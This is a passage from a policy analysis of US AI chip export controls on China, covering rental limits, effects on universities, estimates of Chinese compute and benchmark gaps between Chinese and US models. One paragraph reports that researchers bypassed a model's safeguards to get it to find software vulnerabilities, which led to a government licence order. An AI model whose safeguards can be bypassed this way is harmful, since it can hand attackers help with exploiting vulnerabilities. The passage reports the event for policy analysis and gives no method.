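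But these governments had little choice. Huawei will produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese developers want all of it, so a country that decided to switch would struggle to find enough chips. The argument will get a fairer test if China overcomes its memory shortage and has AI chips to spare, perhaps around 2030.

Trade figures can overstate how far the shift has gone. The German think tank DGAP found that China's exports of computing goods were 43.5% higher in 2025 than in 2021, with Malaysia, Vietnam and India among the main destinations. But this category includes all kinds of computer hardware, and DGAP notes that Chinese manufacturers route exports to other markets through Southeast Asia.

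Developers in many countries use Chinese AI models because anyone can download them for free and they run on Nvidia's chips. CSIS's prediction about Chinese leadership in open-source AI could therefore come true even if no country buys an Ascend chip, however strict the export rules are.

### Who gets the chips that Chinese tenants give up?

Supporters of the rental limit say the chips will go to American companies instead, which is quite likely for chips Nvidia has not yet delivered. American companies already buy most of the world's AI chips, and 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet customer demand in 2026 or 2027. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. During a shortage, Nvidia should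 find other buyers for the same production capacity.

Chips already installed in Johor are harder to reassign. An American developer would have to want them in that location, trust the operator and accept how the servers are connected. James Chai, a researcher at a Singapore institute, told the Wall Street Journal that only American firms could match the demand from Chinese clients. Operators may have to cut their prices to attract American firms. Some operators had written contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if US rules changed.

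Aolani is the best-documented example. It had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026, and ByteDance is its major customer. In September it signed FriendliAI, a San Francisco company, as a customer. It aims for American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027, but one new customer isn't evidence that it will reach that target.

Analysts at Malaysia's Kenanga Investment Bank also think large American cloud companies that struggle to build at home could move projects to Malaysia, where developers have secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of data centres. The rule makes this easier by exempting American companies from the new licence requirement. But a company such as Amazon might build its own data centre in Johor instead of renting an empty one from an operator that lost ByteDance as a customer.

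Chinese tenants may also keep some of the chips. BIS could grant licences, or ByteDance could use GPUs in Johor only to recommend videos. Reliable data on new tenants will not exist before the licence deadline in February 2027. The Wall Street Journal reports that some people in the industry expect a third outcome, in which small companies that serve only Chinese customers smuggle their chips into China because that may be more profitable.

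## How the restrictions reach universities and research partners

The US chip rules apply to a university laboratory that wants only eight chips much as they apply to ByteDance. Chinese universities already faced other US restrictions before the chip rules, and joint research between the United States and China began to decline in about 2019, three years before the first broad chip controls. In June 2026 the United States also briefly required licences for foreigners to use two American AI models, which cut off people in both allied and rival countries.

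### Which rules apply to a university

A supplier needs a licence to send an H100 to any university in China. If the university is on the Entity List, as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology are, the supplier usually also needs one for ordinary American goods and software. Soon after BIS listed the Harbin institute in 2020, the institute lost access to MATLAB, a mathematics program that engineers use worldwide.

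US law treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even inside an American laboratory. Research that a university is free to publish is generally exempt. Using a chip doesn't give the user the technology for making it, so a Chinese doctoral student at an American university can normally train models on the university's H100s. But a project that relies on a manufacturer's confidential designs may need a licence before the same student can join.

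Joint computing centres outside China have become riskier since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited how much computing power a data centre can provide to Chinese users without a licence. The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to Chinese "companies", but its description of the new control refers to any "entity" headquartered in China, which seems to include universities. Few academic partnerships would reach the limit of about 758 H100s.

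A small centre could still break the older 2023 rule, as BIS now interprets it. If a centre in Singapore bought 64 H100s and a Chinese partner university used more than half of their computing power, the supplier might have needed a licence. Both rules depend on where an institution is headquartered, not on its staff's nationality, so a Chinese scientist employed by a French university would not normally count towards either limit.

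The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year, that would have suited universities outside the embargoed countries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed the exception in November 2026, in the same rule that added licence requirements for Brazil, Singapore and three other countries. A university in São Paulo now seems to need a licence even for one server of eight H100s.

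### Shortages caused by rules and by prices

An American university can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, but that may not be many. At the prices in the Financial Times report on smuggling, a laboratory with $1 million could buy three eight-chip servers in the United States or two on the Chinese black market. The American laboratory would have 24 chips and the Chinese one 16, a difference of eight due to the restrictions.

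The effect is larger than this comparison suggests for a university that refuses to buy smuggled chips, since it cannot get these chips at any price, and smaller for one that can do its work on Huawei's chips or rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company.

Purchase records show that some Chinese universities still get restricted chips. Kondi found 56 such chips in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, at about $30,000 each. C4ADS argues that the buyers used their academic status to justify imports and obscure military ties, but the purposes stated in its published examples are mostly civilian. Peking University's Health Science Centre bought restricted networking equipment for a medical AI platform, and Minzu University bought a facial-recognition server for a "smart classroom". C4ADS considers the Minzu purchase especially worrying because the government has used facial recognition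 against ethnic minorities.

The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often sold them. The records cover universities from Beijing to Kunming, but they include only published contracts and tenders, so they can't be used to count the laboratories that wanted chips and didn't get them.

Some researchers have looked for substitutes in discarded equipment. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, a 2025 study, tested whether the CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia had sold for cryptocurrency mining, could run AI models. The researchers wanted to relieve shortages in places such as mainland China, which they attributed to the export controls. Their project is evidence that the shortage affects some researchers, but it doesn't show how common the shortage is.

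Public information about larger Chinese machines is also poor, partly because of American policy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often prompted American restrictions, which probably led China to announce fewer of them. The study's database covers only 10–20% of the computing power in China. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Chinese academics without their own GPUs can use a large public machine.

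Researchers in most countries other than the United States and China depend on foreign computing power, even if no export rule limits their purchases. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that those two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI.

### Sanctions and conferences

In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, came close to excluding researchers from many Chinese companies. Its handbook, published on 23 March, barred papers from sanctioned institutions and linked to a US Treasury search tool. The tool covers many organisations that the law did not require NeurIPS to exclude, including Huawei and the AI company SenseTime. The organisers apologised four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws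 confusion, apology*.

The corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* is much narrower, excluding only people and institutions on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and those who represent or are affiliated with them, because the law treats reviewing, editing and publishing their papers as a prohibited service. BIS's separate Entity List restricts exports, so a university on it can still submit papers unless the Treasury has also sanctioned it.

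The reaction in China outlasted the mistake. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential scientific body, withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the association has also kept its decision not to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. Chinese researchers presented more papers than Americans at the previous year's conference. For many of them, the loss of Chinese funding may now be a bigger obstacle than American sanctions.

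### Co-authorship before and after the chip rules

Joint research between the US and China was already weakening when BIS restricted AI chip exports in October 2022. According to The Wire China, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (2022) finds a similar turning point in most scientific disciplines. It measures the "affinity" between two countries rather than just the number of joint papers, which can rise because both countries publish more.

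The timing suggests that earlier American policies contributed. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many scientists of Chinese heritage. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) finds that the share of China–US papers with an author who had affiliations in more than one country fell significantly between 2018 and 2021. This may mean that fewer researchers held posts in both countries. The study also mentions university restrictions, lower demand for visas, and fewer American study and research places.

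The pandemic then made travel difficult. The number of joint AI papers grew about fourfold from 2010 to 2021 but by only 2.1% in 2021, according to Stanford figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The same study finds that the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to less China–US collaboration. The chip controls began more than two years into that period.

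AI itself may also have changed who writes papers together. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examines articles in the journal PLOS ONE and finds that, between 2022 and 2025, teams became smaller only when the first author was not from the native English-speaking group. It suggests that technology may be part of the reason. For example, researchers who can get help with their English from an AI model may have less need for an English-speaking co-author.

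These studies can't separate the effect of the chip controls from other causes. The decline began in 2019, before the controls, but they may have deepened it by leaving Chinese partners with fewer chips or by making American universities more cautious. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people now worry about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university. The chip rules don't forbid such a talk, so the caution probably comes more from investigations and general political tension.

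A better test would compare research that needs many advanced chips with research that needs few. If joint work fell faster in the chip-heavy research after October 2022, the chip rules would be a more likely cause. Researchers could match papers by year, place of publication and number of authors, as *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) did to compare 3,229 joint AI papers with papers from only one of the countries.

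### Open models as a substitute for chips

A laboratory that can't afford to train a large model can download an open one and adapt it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restrictions made open models more valuable to Chinese developers.

The main evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The study compares how often users copied projects in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking. For projects related to language models, copying rose by 14.3 copies per 100 projects per week among users associated with China, and by 1.2 among those associated with the United States.

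However, the study assigns users to a country by the time of day, counting copies made up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If these hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub uses in its public records, the "Chinese" group includes most of the European working day and the morning on the American east coast.

Popular AI releases also fell within the periods studied. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek's V3 model came out 24 days after the December 2024 rules. Jin and colleagues compare AI projects with other projects, which helps control for general changes in GitHub use but not for a surge of interest in a new AI model. They describe their results as associations, not as proof that the restrictions caused the copying.

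They also find that, relative to Americans, Chinese researchers published more on making AI run with less hardware after October 2022. This measure compares the number of contributions from each country, not their share of each country's AI research, so rapid growth in Chinese AI research could raise it even if Chinese researchers' priorities had not changed.

The evidence that open models are useful to researchers with few chips is stronger. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases with 1,792 versions that others had adapted, and the best of these often matched or beat the official ones. The gains were largest for small models, which need the least hardware. American and Chinese researchers also mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates, so these models help laboratories in both countries.

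Researchers can download open models, but they still need chips to study how large models learn during training. Running the largest open models also takes more chips than many laboratories have.

### Licences for frontier models

In June 2026 the US government restricted the use of AI models directly. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defence partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

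The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed no unusual ability, because many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time.

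The order went further than the Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the export of model weights but not the use of a model over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. The Commerce Department justified the order partly by the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. But the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

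On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, including their foreign employees. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign researchers can therefore use Fable 5 without a licence. But according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, the Commerce Department reserved the right in its withdrawal letter to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule in November did not settle whether BIS can restrict remote use of a model.

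Partners in allied countries had no special protection. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users there lost access without warning or contractual remedy, and that the government had published no criteria for its decision. Some waited longer than others to get access back. On 30 June, Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its international cyber-defence partners could use Mythos 5 again.

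The government can also limit access without requiring a licence. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

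A university that owns H100 chips can keep using them even if the United States stops selling them, but a university that uses a model over the internet can lose access within hours. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny its allies GPS in a crisis.

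Few countries can afford to build a leading AI model, so open models have been recommended as partial insurance. Nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that a university has already downloaded, though Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing new models. Open models are also weaker at some of the work that allied partners wanted Mythos 5 for. In British and American government tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven.

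## Estimates of China's total compute and the months of delay

Chinese developers use chips made in China, imported legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. Recent estimates put their total in late 2026 at about 4.6 to 6 million H100-equivalents, between a seventh and a fifth of what the United States has. According to one model, the November 2026 limit on renting could delay the growth of China's most useful computing power by about six months. The delay to its AI models would probably be shorter.

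### Adding up the chips

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, estimated each source of chips separately, converted everything to H100-equivalents and added the results:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
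| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and sold versions of their chips made specifically for China. These imports include about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 H800s. The H20s contribute less than twice as much to the total as the H800s, despite being 13 times as numerous, because each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Counting in H100 equivalents ignores memory, so the total understates how much the H20s add to China's inference capacity.

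Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is next with about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria counted 600,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips, twice Epoch AI's current estimate. Using Epoch AI's estimate would lower the total by about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing the smuggling figure with Epoch AI's 660,000 would add about 200,000.

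Rented compute is much harder to estimate. Zakaria started with known projects, most importantly a ByteDance cluster in Johor, and added allowances for other regions and undiscovered rentals. Another analysis from spring 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. According to the analysis, the lower figure is more likely if press reports are accurate.

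Estimates of how much computing power China rents now can also be too high if they include future capacity. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), large cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power in contracts of five to seven years. Some of those contracts may cover servers that are not running yet.

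### Checking the total against demand

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from the work its chips do. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendations, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumed that chips in service run at 55% of capacity, which raises the number needed to 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 560,000.

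Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not fully installed. Dividing 560,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total. Corvino and Zakaria had not shared their results beforehand.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total depends heavily on the 20% figure. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. It would also be surprising if four out of five chips were idle in a country where buyers pay about 50% extra for smuggled servers, though many small, scattered groups of chips could be idle while large clusters are full. The calculation is better evidence for a minimum of roughly half a million H100-equivalents than for a total of 2.8 million.

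### Why some reports give much lower totals

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a higher estimate in October 2026, in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that IFP estimates China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the time of the report and projects 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Both totals include Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity. American-designed chips would provide about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents, and chips from other designers would provide the remaining 3.1 million or so.

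The same article opens with much lower figures, 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These count only the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's April total is also 2.8 million, but it covers chips of every kind, a year and a half earlier.

Before the November rule, IFP expected renting to grow from 22% to 32% of China's computing power.

In November, ChinaTalk published a new model in which rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power, compared with more than a third in the April count. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips suitable for training leading models amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If these are nearly all the rented chips, China's total is about 6 million H100-equivalents, well above IFP's figure. ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are illustrative.

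Much of the increase since April is real growth. The April count relied largely on chips sold by the end of 2025. Since then, Huawei has been making chips at a rate of nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, and the sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 in ten months. The rented total has risen by less than 700,000, which suggests that the April estimate of rented compute was too high.

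Chinese officials measure computing power in exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* cites Liu Wenqiang, of a Chinese government research centre, who put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if Liu was counting 16-bit operations, or 1.3 million if he was counting 8-bit operations. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives a similar projection for 2026 of 2,576.5 exaflops, by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur.

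Even the higher conversion gives a million fewer chips than IFP's figure of about 3.6 million inside China, which excludes rented capacity. Official figures may leave out smuggled chips, which would explain some of the difference.

| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, from supply | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Chips in China and rented abroad |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Same |
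| IFP | October 2026 | 4.6 million | Same |
| IFP, forecast | End of 2027 | 8.8 million | Same |
| IFP, renting only | 2026 | 1 million | Chips rented abroad |
| IFP, renting only, forecast | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | Chips rented abroad |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | Chips in China and rented abroad |
| Liu Wenqiang | September 2026 | 1.3–2.6 million (converted) | Probably chips in China |

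### How much depends on smuggling and renting

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's April count gives a similar share, 52%. But if rented chips are now only about a fifth of the total, smuggled chips have to make up more than a quarter for Grunewald's estimate to hold. A quarter of IFP's total is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Epoch AI thinks had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That is possible, but smugglers would have had to bring in almost as much computing power in 2026 as in the two previous years combined.

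Licensed sales of the H200 have added little to China's total compute so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have reached mainland China since December 2025, which is less than 1% of the total by IFP's count. According to ChinaTalk, the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for their own data centres in Southeast Asia would have roughly doubled Chinese companies' computing power abroad.

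### Why the US–China ratio ranges from 7 to 1 to 50 to 1

Published comparisons vary widely, mostly because they compare different things. Some count all the chips in two countries, others only what leading developers can use, and others a single year's production.

Epoch AI used customs records to compare the United States and China, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. It found that the United States received 72% of the AI computing power supplied to the world between 2022 and mid-2026 and China received about 10%, a ratio of about 7 to 1, according to 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). The American share was 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, and reached 78% in the first half of 2026. If China's share stayed near 10%, the ratio for the newest chips is about 8 to 1.

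China received 18% of the chips by number, and its average chip was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Customs records may miss chips that smugglers moved to China after they were first delivered elsewhere.

The world total provides a check on these shares. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that more than 60 of the largest data centres, some still under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million in July 2026. ChinaTalk used a total of 20 million in April, but that figure probably describes the end of 2025. The world's stock doubles every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so 20 million at the end of 2025 would have become 40 million by July.

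If the United States has 72% of 44 million H100-equivalents, it has about 32 million. That is about 9 times IFP's figure for chips inside China and about 7 times its figure that includes rented chips. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution also gives a ratio of roughly 7 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

IFP's widely quoted ratio of 16 to 1 is between leading labs, but 80,000 Hours presents it as a comparison of the United States and China. That can't be right if IFP's own total for China is correct, because sixteen times 4.6 million is 74 million, far more than the estimated world total.

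The ratio between labs can be higher than the ratio between countries if China divides its chips among more developers or uses more of them for other work. Only three of the large data centres on Epoch AI's list are in China. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that fierce competition between Chinese companies makes it hard to concentrate their computing power in one place.

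The highest ratios compare production. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 25 times Huawei's by computing power, and McGuire expects the ratio to rise to 50 in 2027. These ratios leave out China's smaller chipmakers and all the chips China imports, smuggles, rents or already owns. They are useful for judging whether China could replace foreign chips, but they greatly exaggerate the current American advantage.

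| Ratio | Who is compared | What is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | Countries | All chips, including those China rents |
| 7 or 8 to 1 | Countries | Chips delivered, 2022–2026 or early 2026 |
| 9 to 1 | Countries | Chips installed in each country |
| 16 to 1 | Leading labs | Chips the labs can use, including rented ones |
| 25 to 1 | Nvidia and Huawei | Production in 2026 |
| 50 to 1 | Nvidia and Huawei | Forecast production in 2027 |

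The choice of comparison can affect policy. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's AI computing power at 10% of America's. China is already over that limit by every national comparison in the table, but well under it by the ratio between labs.

### ChinaTalk's model of the rental rule

ChinaTalk's November model estimates how much the new limit on renting will slow the growth of China's computing power. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, to leave out those too small to train leading models. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, so they make up a third of the computing power in the clusters counted, compared with a fifth of China's total. The clusters counted hold about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.2 million are rented.

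In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data to and from China. A reader objected that such delays hardly matter for training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The objection seems right, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer can send the training data there beforehand.

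The model then compares China's computing power with and without the rule. A three-month delay means that China reaches in June the amount it would otherwise have had in March. ChinaTalk found that blocking each additional 10% of the rented computing power adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, so the article's headline figure of six months corresponds to a rule that blocks somewhat more than half of the rented computing power.

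A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. China rents a third of its computing power suitable for leading models, so stopping 55% of that renting removes about 18% of the total. IFP's forecast of growth from 4.6 to 8.8 million implies that China's total grows about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, China needs four and a half months to make up the 18%. But IFP also expected renting to become more important. If the rented share would otherwise have risen from a third to a little over 40%, the loss is 23% and the delay is six months.

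The delay depends heavily on how fast China can add chips from other sources. Liu's figure for September was 146% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, China would make up the same 18% in less than three months. IDC and Inspur forecast average growth of only 50% a year from 2025 to 2030, in which case the delay would be six months even if renting did not become more important.

### How much renting will the rule stop?

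ChinaTalk attributes about half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about how much rented computing power the rule will actually stop. This depends on how much the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much renting continues in secret. The following table uses made-up percentages to show how the three combine, assuming 1.1 months of delay for each 10% stopped:

| Share covered | Share of that licensed | Share of the rest that continues in secret | Renting stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
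|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | None | 95% | 10 months |
| 95% | 20% | 25% | 57% | 6 months |
| 95% | 50% | 25% | 36% | 4 months |
| 60% | 50% | 40% | 18% | 2 months |

On paper, the rule covers nearly all the rented clusters ChinaTalk could identify, but the exemption for recommender systems could shrink that share considerably. ChinaTalk also reads the rule as excluding data centres inside the United States, which would let a Chinese company rent chips in Virginia instead. ChinaTalk expects BIS to settle that point.

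Licensing is even harder to predict. BIS expects about a hundred additional applications a year and has not said how it will decide them. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. A week after BIS issued the rule, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion.

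The estimate also depends on how much Chinese companies would have rented without the rule. SemiAnalysis had expected large Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, while IFP expected total renting to almost triple by the end of 2027. The two forecasts use different units, and newer chips do more computing with the same power, but IFP's forecast implies faster growth and therefore a larger loss from the rule.

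ChinaTalk left the new restrictions on foundries out of its model because it couldn't tell which companies would get licences. If TSMC and Samsung make fewer AI chips for Chinese designers, the November rules as a whole will cause a longer delay than the limit on renting alone.

### From delayed chips to delayed models

Losing six months of growth in computing power sets Chinese models back by less than six months, because better algorithms can make up some of the loss. At 1.7-fold growth a year, China would have about 23% less computing power than it otherwise would. If algorithms improve at the three- to sixfold yearly rates used in the general delay formula, and Chinese developers get the new methods on time, China would make up that shortfall in about six weeks to two months.

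This is close to a forecast made after the rule appeared. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, compared with the average of seven months that Epoch AI measured. But Ahmed also includes the effect of American efforts to stop distillation, so the chip rules would not account for all of the extra two months.

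Chinese models could fall further behind if a shortage of chips also slows the experiments that produce better algorithms. The effect would also vary between companies. A developer that trains on Huawei chips in China would lose little directly, while one that planned its next model around a rented cluster in Johor could lose far more than the national average.

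## Tests of AI models: how large the gap is and what explains it

Tests of finished models measure delay more directly than chip counts do. On the main index that combines many tests, the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap almost disappears when people vote for the answers they prefer, but it widens on secret tests and simulated cyberattacks. On most measures, the gap is well below the 13 months estimated in one calculation from America's advantage in compute. Researchers disagree about how much of that difference comes from copying.

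### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. No benchmark is useful for long, because new models soon get nearly full marks on it. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams.

The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model an ability C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is:

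score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. It can then compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

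Epoch AI converts scores into months by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding how long ago the leading American model was no better, ignoring differences of up to one point. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, so the gap reached 14 months. That was the longest gap between 2023 and the end of 2025, while the shortest was four months and the average was seven.

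The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops suddenly. Measurements taken just after a big Chinese release are therefore much smaller than those taken just before. In December 2025, for instance, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old.

Scores for single models are also imprecise. The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so each point represents a little less than four weeks of progress. The uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 141 to 147, or about five months of progress. An average over three years is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

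Chips may not explain the whole gap. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, while the leading American ones are closed, and Epoch AI finds a similar gap between open and closed models. A company that gives its model away earns less money to fund the next one, whatever chips it can buy.

### Kimi K3 and the models released since

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some commentators concluded that the gap had closed. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) put the gap at a few weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

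These claims relied heavily on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 57, comparable to GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so by this measure Kimi K3 was less than three months behind.

The gap is somewhat larger on the ECI. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, gives scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. That five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the recent rate. Thezvi's *On Kimi K3* points out that an early, unofficial ECI score for Kimi K3 was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models.

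American developers have since pulled further ahead. Ahmed cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

Part of that 18-point gap comes from a change in the index. In October, Artificial Analysis shifted 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The top model's lead over the best open one immediately grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Comparing today's scores with July's would therefore exaggerate how much ground Chinese developers have lost since then. It would be fairer to say the old index understated the gap.

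### Why the measures disagree

Kimi K3's results vary enormously from test to test:

| Test | Task | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | Build web pages, which people then compare | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| AA-Briefcase | Do office work using large collections of files | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 39% | Close to 90% |
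| ExploitBench | Turn a software flaw into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

The Decoder reports the web-page and mathematics scores. The web-page ranking depends on human preference. On Arena, the best-known site for such rankings, people see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Its scores work like chess ratings, so a model with a 400-point lead should win ten votes for every one it loses.

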